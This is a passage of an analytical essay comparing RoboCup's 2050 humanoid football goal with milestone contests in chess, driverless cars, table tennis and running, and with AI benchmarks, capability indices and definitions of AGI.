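The timing also suggests that the goal wasn't the main cause of the improvement. RoboCup had the same goal for over 25 years, and its largest humanoids still needed handlers in 2024, so the goal alone can't explain a jump within two years. Cheap, sturdy robots and working training methods are a better explanation, because both arrived just before the jump. RoboCup's president, Ubbo Visser, credited new hardware and AI when he announced the eleven-a-side match.

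The goal may still have helped teams prepare for faster robots. B-Human had developed its passing on slow robots for years, and needed only a few months to make it work on fast ones. Without RoboCup, there would probably still have been humanoids that could walk at 2 m/s in 2026, but it is unlikely that two universities would have had the software for an eleven-a-side humanoid match. That software came mainly from the yearly competition, though. Teams needed opponents, rules and published code every summer, and would have needed them just as much if the founders had never set a date for the final match.

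### What would separate the explanations

Two kinds of experiment could show how much of the robots' improvement came from their bodies, their training and RoboCup's own software. In the simplest, a team would play its program against itself on identical robots, with one side using Booster's standard walking and the other using the team's own learned walking. Repeating this with an older body would show the effect of the hardware. The older body could not easily be a NAO, because B-Human's new code release no longer supports that robot, according to its *Change Log 2026* (2026). The team could play these matches in simulation first.

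A second experiment would run the same football software on robots from manufacturers without a background in RoboCup. If those robots played as well as the T1, RoboCup's influence on Booster's design made little difference to the game. If they fell more often or broke when they fell, designing a robot for football would have mattered.

If RoboCup mainly reflects progress made elsewhere, general skills should improve before football skills. Companies have reason to work on walking, running and getting up because these are useful in factories and homes, whereas kicking a moving ball or heading a high one is useful almost nowhere outside football. In 2026 the robots could walk fast but could not play a flying ball, which fits this pattern. The evidence would be much stronger if someone recorded when each skill first worked outside RoboCup and when it first worked in a match.

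The World Humanoid Robot Games, run by a different organiser, brought together established RoboCup teams and Chinese teams. DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that B-Human beat two Chinese teams, Aurora 21–1 and HyperYe 24–0. If those teams were newcomers using similar robots, the scores would suggest that years in RoboCup had helped a great deal, though the advantage would have been small if newcomers with enough money caught up within a season or two. The organisers could settle this by publishing each team's robot, its budget and the number of years it has competed.

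## Other contests with a fixed target

Nobody can yet know what a robot victory over the World Cup holders would show about robots in general. Machines have already beaten people at chess and distance running, driven themselves across a desert, and won table tennis matches against professionals. Those cases show how much people can learn from a milestone once it is reached, and how easily they read too much into it.

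### Chess

Chess programmers spent decades pursuing one target, the human world champion, under rules that never changed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* credits Alan Turing with writing the first published program that could play a whole game, in 1951. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

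That date was as bad a forecast as any on RoboCup's roadmaps, but chess also had ratings that showed programmers how far they had to go. Chess machines seldom played the best humans, so their builders had to estimate their strength on the human rating scale in advance. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since the 1980s, and AI Impacts found no sudden leap in the best rating between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress.

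Deep Blue, the chess machine that finally won, grew out of work that began at Carnegie Mellon University and moved to IBM. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the builders made the machine faster at every step.

| Machine | First played | Positions searched per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 50,000 | – |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 700,000 to 2 million | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
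| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4 to 7 million | Beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 50 to 100 million | Lost to Kasparov 4–2 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 100 to 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

Deep Blue searched through possible sequences of moves and scored the positions at the end of each one. Its 480 chess chips did most of the searching and scoring. Each chip contained an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, laid out like a chessboard, and scored a position on about 8,000 features, such as how well pawns sheltered the king. The team set most of the weights for these features by hand. Grandmasters compiled a book of about 4,000 opening positions. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Kasparov looked at perhaps two positions a second.

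The 1997 match was weak evidence about whether Deep Blue or Kasparov was stronger. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. That is 58% of the points, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 60 points with a standard error of about 100. Kasparov led 6.5 to 5.5 over the 1996 and 1997 matches combined, though the 1996 machine was weaker. IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match, so nobody could repeat it.

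Later chess programs were clearly stronger than the best humans. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports a rating of 3558 for the best program in July 2020, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human. The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the gap is approximate, but it is far too large to be a mistake. Because ratings have no ceiling, they continued to show which programs were better for years after people could no longer beat them.

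Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 showed much less about general ability than about chess. Some people had long taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and Kasparov said he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect". But Deep Blue's chips could not have played draughts. The win showed that very fast search combined with expert knowledge was enough to beat the champion. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself by playing against itself, reached a chess rating of nearly 3500 in 2017, and the same method worked for Go and shogi. Both programs could beat a world champion at chess, but that milestone alone could not show which had the more general method.

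IBM's *Deep Blue* lists later uses of the technology in financial modelling, data mining and drug research. The American Physical Society also reported that Campbell and his colleagues applied what they had learned to other problems that needed enormous amounts of computation. These claims should be discounted somewhat. Although the chess chips were specialised, the computer that held them was an existing product, and IndustryWeek noted that similar systems were already doing scientific and commercial work at more than 2,800 sites. Weather forecasters and drug companies would have had parallel computers without the chess match. The clearest by-product was much better training tools for chess players.

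### The DARPA Grand Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed a desert course fastest, provided it finished within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set out on the 142-mile (229 km) route from Barstow, California, on 13 March 2004. According to DARPA (2014), the best covered 7.5 miles.

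DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a different route of 132 miles (212 km) in Nevada. Stanley, a Volkswagen fitted out by Stanford University, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. Three other vehicles also finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, the truck TerraMax, stopped overnight in the desert and finished the next day after about 13 hours of driving, at an average of 10.2 miles an hour.

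DARPA (2006) listed the distance for every entrant in its report to Congress, which makes it possible to see more than the winner.

| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 106 | 195 |
| Vehicles at the start | 15 | 23 |
| Route | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Best distance | About 7 miles | 132 miles |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 |

The median vehicle of the 23 in 2005 travelled 26 miles, about a fifth of the route. The field was still far from reliable, but the typical entrant had gone more than three times as far as the best one 19 months earlier. The two routes were different, and a gentler one could explain part of the gain, but not most of it, because all but one of the 2005 vehicles beat the best distance of 2004.

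DARPA set conditions as well as distances. Its *Grand Challenge Rules* for 2004 let the chief judge change the rules at any time, including to exclude entries that could win "without demonstrating the desired technical achievement". The rules gave the example of a huge vehicle that drives in a straight line and crushes whatever is in its way. Rossi and colleagues imagined a similar stunt for RoboCup, a goalkeeper the size of the goal. In 2005 DARPA showed teams the exact route only two hours before their start, so they could not rehearse it.

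DARPA had picked a problem for which the hardware was ready. It judged every vehicle in the 2005 race mechanically capable of finishing, and the contest was largely "a software race". RoboCup's humanoid teams, by contrast, had their teamwork software ready years before their robots' legs.

DARPA claimed in its 2006 report that the race proved conclusively that autonomous vehicles could cross rough ground at useful speeds and distances, but added that driving safely in all environments, particularly near people, remained unsolved. It therefore set a harder test in 2007, the Urban Challenge, in a mock city with moving traffic. Six of the 11 vehicles finished, and the judges awarded points for obeying California's driving rules as well as for time.

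Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that had hired leading people from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, began a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, at first mostly with safety drivers. It opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, fifteen years after Stanley won the desert race. The race left out most of what makes a taxi service hard, including pedestrians, cyclists, and the need to drive correctly on almost every trip instead of once.

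In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the armed forces missed it by a wide margin.

It is hard to say how much the races sped up the development of driverless cars, and DARPA wrote in 2014 that their effects were not easy to quantify. One by-product is easier to trace. Team DAD, from Morgan Hill, California, built a rotating laser sensor with 64 beams for the 2005 race. Its vehicle went only 26 miles, but the team's company, Velodyne, sold the sensor to other teams for the Urban Challenge and then to developers of driverless cars.

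### Table tennis

*Inside Project Ace*, from Sony's research division Sony AI, dates the first robot table tennis prototypes to 1983. For most of the time since, robots have played beginners or amateurs, often with altered equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin. Sony AI built a robot called Ace to play by the normal rules.

Ace is an eight-jointed arm on a moving base. Nine cameras locate the ball in three dimensions, and three other camera systems with steerable mirrors measure its spin (Sony AI, 2026). Ace learned its rallying strokes through reinforcement learning in simulation. It would fail the 2050 goal's requirement for a humanoid because it has no legs or head and its cameras stand around the table.

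In April 2025 Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals it played, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week. Ace returned more than 75% of balls spinning at up to 450 radians (about 72 turns) a second. In December it played two other professionals and beat one.

Sony AI set a one-year goal of beating a ranked professional by the time *Nature* published the first results in April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of best-of-three matches against eight professionals between February and April of that year. The table sorts the players by gender because men and women have separate world rankings.

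| Player | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (women) | 5 | Yes | 100% |
| Kihara (women) | 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Shiomi (women) | 32 | No | 75%, then 100% |
| Nagao (women) | 195 | No | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (men) | 99 | Yes | 33% |
| Okano (men) | 179 | No | 100% |
| Igarashi (men) | 211 | Yes | 50% |
| Ono (men) | 296 | No | 0% |

Ace beat all of the eight at least once except Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the group. After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano, a double Olympic silver medallist, guessed that it might rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a stronger serve or more power could break through its defence. Sony AI's measurements support part of her explanation. Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not match their heaviest spin.

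The conditions favoured the robot in two ways. First, all eight players were facing it for the first time, and Hirano said she could find no weakness to work on because it had no emotions to read. Only Shiomi came back, three weeks later, and she lost every match of that visit. Ace was retraining on shots from earlier matches, so her return doesn't show whether people would learn to beat it. Second, the matches were shorter than major international singles matches, which usually go to the best of five or seven games, and a short match gives the weaker player more of a chance.

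The "official rules" for Sony AI's April 2025 matches were those of the Japanese professional league, which probably explains why four games ended 11–10. The difference from the international laws is small, but those laws require a lead of two points, so the four games would have continued.

Humanoid robots were much further behind. Table tennis became an event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, with 12 teams. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots had no vision of their own and relied on ten cameras mounted around the table. The robot rallied with Ding in a demonstration at the opening ceremony, not in a match.

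### Running races

In April 2025, only 6 of the 21 robots finished Beijing's first half marathon for humanoid robots, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. At the second race, on 19 April 2026, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor finished the 21 km in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds the month before, in Lisbon.

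| Runner | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Winning robot, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s |
| Human record, 2026 | 57:20 | 6.1 m/s |
| Winning robot, 2026 | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| Remote-controlled robot, 2026 | 48:19 | 7.3 m/s |

The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) explains that the fastest robot, which finished in 48:19, did not win because a person steered it. The winner navigated autonomously and finished in 50:26.

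*Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports that the winner's speed more than tripled in a year, while the field grew from about 20 teams to more than 100. This is a gain in speed, endurance and reliability on legs, but a very selective one. Honor's robot ran for 50 minutes at more than three times the top speed of B-Human's footballers, so anyone who used the half marathon to measure how well humanoids move would badly overrate the footballers.

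### The contests side by side

| Contest | Horizon | Were the rules fixed? | Continuous measure | Who judged | What followed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against the world champion | 46 years from the first program | Yes | Elo rating | Chess officials, at a match IBM sponsored | IBM retired the machine; other programs kept improving |
| DARPA desert race | 19 months from the first race | The task was; the route and prize changed | Distance, then time | DARPA | City race in 2007; driverless taxis for the public in 2020 |
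| Table tennis against professionals | 42 years from the first prototypes | Yes, with a league's variations | Share of matches won, shot speed and spin | Outside umpires for some matches, Sony AI for the rest | Stronger opponents; too early for products |
| Half marathon against the human record | One year from the first race | The distance was | Time | Race organisers | Too early to tell |
| RoboCup's 2050 goal | 53 years from the first tournament | FIFA's rules for the final; yearly rules change | Ratings in simulation, none yet for humanoids | A referee for the match; nobody yet for the limits on robots | – |

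Chess, the desert race and the half marathon each had a number that measured progress long before anyone succeeded. The 2004 desert race failed by the prize's own condition, and R&D World (2025) calls it "a clear failure", but the 7.5 miles covered out of 142 gave the next year's teams a baseline. DARPA could have measured improvement against it even if nobody had finished in 2005 either. A pass-or-fail goal provides no such measure. If robots lose to the World Cup holders in 2050, the score will be a very poor guide to how close they are, and without a rating for humanoids there will be no other record of their progress.

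Even with a good measure, however, a machine could succeed by a narrow route. Deep Blue, Ace and the running robots all met the terms of their contests with narrower abilities than an onlooker might assume. Ace, the table tennis robot, had no onboard vision, and the running robots could do little besides run. RoboCup's founders closed off some of these routes by requiring autonomous humanoids and a whole game. As a result, bodies, vision and teamwork all had to improve together, which is one reason the goal has taken so long.

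The contests also differ in how far competitors could prepare for the exact test. DARPA kept its route secret. IBM knew its opponent, and Campbell and colleagues write that some of Deep Blue's new features addressed specific problems from the 1996 games against Kasparov. The team also prepared openings specifically for him, but none came up in 1997. A RoboCup team would know its opponents years ahead from thousands of hours of recorded matches. The opponents would need the same chance to study the robots, or the first match would mostly measure the effect of surprise.

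DARPA's race also suggests a way to keep RoboCup's builders from choosing the limits that suit them. DARPA entered no vehicle, and its rules barred federal organisations from entering, so its chief judge could forbid a stunt without helping a team of his own. RoboCup could give the same power to people who neither build robots nor play for the champions.

These lessons rest on four contests, which are famous largely because machines won them. Contests that nobody wins tend to be forgotten, even when they were just as well designed. In 2007, the Google Lunar X Prize offered 20 million dollars to the first private team to land a craft on the moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. It had exact conditions and independent judges. The organisers extended the deadline several times, and the prize expired in March 2018 with no winner.

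## What carries over to AI benchmarks and AGI timelines

AI researchers also track progress with tests that they later replace with harder ones, but they usually wait longer than RoboCup does. The Humanoid League removed the coloured poles and the orange ball while most of its robots still played badly. AI benchmark designers more often wait until the best models score near the top before writing a new one.

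### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the older SWE-bench and removed the unfair ones. Developers soon reported a score on it for almost every new model.

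In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair with any other name failed. If nobody can solve those 82 problems without outside knowledge, the highest honest score is 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

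The second reason was that models had been trained on the answers, because the projects are public and their repairs end up in companies' training text. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and repair, including the line numbers, from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed that it recalled a detail from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI showed the model's reasoning for only one of them, so lucky guesses may explain some of the others.

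Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%, so OpenAI was dropping a test on which a rival led. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

A model that has memorized a bug fix can pass a coding test without being able to program. Live football has no close equivalent to this problem. Teams can rehearse, as the University of Texas did with its kick-off trick in the 3D simulation league, and a rehearsed move may win a match or two. But the opponents move and the ball rolls differently each time, so the robots still need to be able to play. Training on millions of simulated kicks improves the skill itself, which helps the robots in every later match.

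### What a saturated test hides

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents complete tasks on the command line. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results for the same seven models on an old and a new version of the benchmark. Cognition sells coding agents, and SWE-2 and SWE-1.7 are its own models.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
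| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

The first six models score within five points of each other on the old version but are spread over almost 38 points on the new one, where SWE-2 drops from first place to fourth. Someone with only the old scores would have thought the six were about equally good. If the harder tasks are the better guide, the old ranking was also wrong.

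Cognition replaced its own benchmark much earlier. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, correct code is now the minimum to expect from a model, so a benchmark should test whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, a few months after the first version, when the best model had scored only 54.6% on version 1.1. But the eight models in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) were all within 11 points of each other on version 1.1. On version 2.0, they range from 17.7% to 45.5%.

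FrontierCode's designers removed help from the prompts, much as the Humanoid League removed the poles that showed a robot which way it was facing. Terminal-Bench tasks describe exactly what the program must do, down to how much faster it has to run. FrontierCode gives a shorter request and leaves the model to work out the rest, for example that a bug in one part of the program also exists in a similar part nearby. A change that fails any essential condition scores zero, and version 2.0 has 43% more of those conditions.

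Cognition writes the test and also sells models that are scored on it, the same conflict of interest that RoboCup's builders have when they write the rules. The new version did not favour the company at first, and SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models. Four weeks later Cognition released SWE-2.1, which scored 41.3%, up from SWE-2's 24.1%. The company attributes the gain to broader training, but an outsider can't easily tell how much came from knowing what the test rewards. By November the highest score was 49.1%, which Anthropic reported for its Claude Fable 5.2.

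### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) in 2019 to test how quickly a system learns something new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. No two tasks share a rule, so memorising the rules of earlier tasks should not help.

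*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains why the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, wrote two further versions. The original version lasted about five years because language models that answer without first working through a problem did badly on it. Models that reason at length before answering did much better at the end of 2024. The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but needed longer chains of reasoning, and an average task took people about 300 seconds instead of 30.

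The grids then became vulnerable to a subtler kind of training on the test. A company can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The model never sees a private task, but it has practised on so many similar tasks that little is new to it. The Foundation believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt did not say which number stood for which colour. This shows that the model had seen ARC tasks, but not how much seeing them raised its score.

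The third version, from March 2026, uses small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of them, with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 53.5% (2024 contest winner) |
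| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 91.25% (2026 contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (best commercial models) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware, so they trail the large commercial models. Even so, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, using an open model on four graphics cards.

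GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it in two ways. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model, the model keeps only the notes it saves between moves. The other set-up also preserves its internal reasoning. OpenAI had already complained about the difference in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history.

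So the same model had either beaten the benchmark or fallen well short of it, depending on the set-up. The Foundation defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as needing no more moves than people, averaged over all the private games, which the system has not seen, but the definition does not specify the set-up. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The standard score is better for comparing companies. The higher score, with reasoning preserved, is better evidence of what an AI system can do, since customers are unlikely to erase its memory between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, and that Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard list with 81.2%.

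The human side of the comparison also needs care. ARC-AGI-2's designers describe all its tasks as solvable by people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten people tried each task and at least two solved it. This means that people could collectively solve every task, but it does not show that any one person could.

The Foundation calls the gap between AI and people a moving target, and it plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. RoboCup also changes its rules every year, but the changes lead towards a match under FIFA's rules. For each new version of ARC, the designers have to decide which human ability AI still lacks, and they learn this mainly from how models did on the last version.

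### Scales that join old tests to new ones

Replacing a benchmark interrupts the record of progress, because a score of 45% on FrontierCode 2.0 can't be compared directly with 54% on version 1.1. In RoboCup's simulation leagues, old programs could play new ones, so their strength could be compared directly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) does something similar for AI models by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale.

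The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the Elo formula with different constants and with the benchmark in place of the opponent. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. A model at 180 should score 95% and one at 190 about 98%, so the same ten-point gain in capability adds only three points to the score. This flattening is called saturation, and it corresponds to a program that wins every match.

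The computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the results at once. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models took both tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. On 11 November 2026 it reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled the record a few days later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is about four months' progress.

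The index partly fills the role of a common opponent. It extends the record beyond the period any one test covers, and benchmarks, unlike old robots, do not wear out. But it assumes that companies did not train their models on the tests' answers. If they did, new models' scores on old benchmarks overstate their ability. This problem does not arise with an old football program, which has no answers for its opponents to memorize.

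It also assumes that ability is mostly one quantity, and the football results showed how that assumption can fail. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports a similar reversal. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 by 59.7% to 50.0%, but lost to it on FrontierCode 2.0 by 19.9% to 41.3%. No single number for each model can reproduce both results. Epoch AI has also found a second pattern in the scores, which separates models that work well as agents from those that are better at mathematics and images. It calls its method an early attempt and wants more consistent test conditions, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show why they are needed.

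The evaluation group METR measures AI models in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and recorded which tasks each model completed. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An hour of skilled work means the same thing whichever tasks are in the set, so the scale relates the models' performance to people's, which neither the ECI nor the football ratings do.

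But the scale works only while the set contains tasks too hard for the models. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested earlier models on it to compare the old and new figures. Only 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or more. A month later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98, and said that the set was nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive because they require paying skilled people for days of work. Epoch AI includes METR's results among the inputs to its index, so the two scales are not independent checks on each other.

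### What would count as artificial general intelligence

The 2050 goal specifies an opponent and a set of rules but not the limits on the robots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, is a final goal that people define in more than one way.

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. OpenAI's charter (2018) sets an economic standard. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed graded levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, bases its definition on a psychological theory of human mental abilities. The forecasting site Metaculus needs written criteria for deciding whether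 AGI has arrived, because its users predict when it will.

| Definition | What it requires | Who judges | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Judges mistake the machine for a person | The judges, after five minutes in Turing's own forecast | Anything that typed conversation doesn't show |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" | OpenAI at first | How to count the work |
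| Morris and colleagues | "Competent": at least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of tasks | Nobody named | Physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The mental range and skill of a well-educated adult | Whoever runs the listed tests | Physical tasks and earnings |
| Metaculus (stronger question) | Two-hour Turing test, two written benchmarks, and assembling a model car | The site's staff | Economic effects |
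| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | ARC Prize, through its benchmarks | Nothing in principle |

Turing made a forecast about fifty years ahead, the same horizon as RoboCup's goal. He expected that an average judge would by then have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a machine side by side. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. So the forecast came true about 25 years late, but few people concluded that AGI had arrived. Five minutes of chat turned out to be a weak test. In the same experiment, judges took even ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the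 time.

Later versions of the game are stricter. A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews, as does Metaculus's stronger question, which also requires judges who are trying to expose the machine.

OpenAI's definition has had money attached to it, and the terms around it have changed the most. Under its 2019 partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI's board would decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover what came after. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, the ability to generate about 100 billion dollars in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 whatever progress its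 technology made. Each revision moved the decision further from OpenAI's board or reduced what depended on it. RoboCup will face the same problem if a sponsor ever offers a large prize for the 2050 match.

The charter's phrase is also hard to measure. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and much valuable work is physical. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). A high score on puzzle games is weak evidence that a system meets the charter's standard.

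Hendrycks and colleagues give the most detailed answer. They list ten abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The choice to weight the abilities equally affects what the total means. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory would score 90%, but it would forget each day's work by the next morning. In football, good passing can't make up for robots that fall over, because the final match tests every skill at once.

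Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks belong in their "wide range". Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) partly filled this gap by naming ten mental abilities, and the company invited outside researchers to write tests for five of them.

Metaculus has the opposite problem. Rewording a question after people have forecast on it would make the old forecasts meaningless, and some of the criteria are now outdated. An easier version of its question about general AI refers to a type of Turing test set by the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. The harder version requires a robot that can build a complicated model car from its instructions, so the forecast date for "general AI" may depend on progress with robot hands.

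The definitions of AGI differ on whether football counts. ARC Prize's "any skill" should include it, given a suitable body, but the definitions from Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. exclude it. A system could therefore meet those two definitions decades before robots beat a World Cup team. The reverse could also happen, since robots can play football well without having other skills, such as writing.

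### Forecasts that missed in opposite directions

RoboCup's Humanoid League missed most of its dated targets because it expected too much, whereas recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, did worst, together with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

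Todd had been more bullish than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned, was still far too low. He predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.

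Eighteen months is a short record, and these forecasts cover a period in which AI improved unusually fast. Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast for chess was almost thirty years too early. A forecaster who corrects for the last error may well make the opposite one next time. FrontierMath can't provide much more evidence, since the score is already 94% and can rise by only six more points.

The two records also measure different things, because the league's rules have to suit its poorest teams, whereas a benchmark forecast is about the best model in the world. For RoboCup's best robots, the errors are in the same direction as Todd's, since exhibition matches against amateurs and with eleven robots a side took place years before the 2014 roadmap expected them. Both communities underestimated how quickly the leaders would improve after a change of method, and RoboCup also overestimated how quickly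 everyone else would follow.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. This is largely because a model can practise millions of times, through reinforcement learning, on tasks that a program can mark. Judging a business plan or a research agenda takes a person, and good judges disagree.

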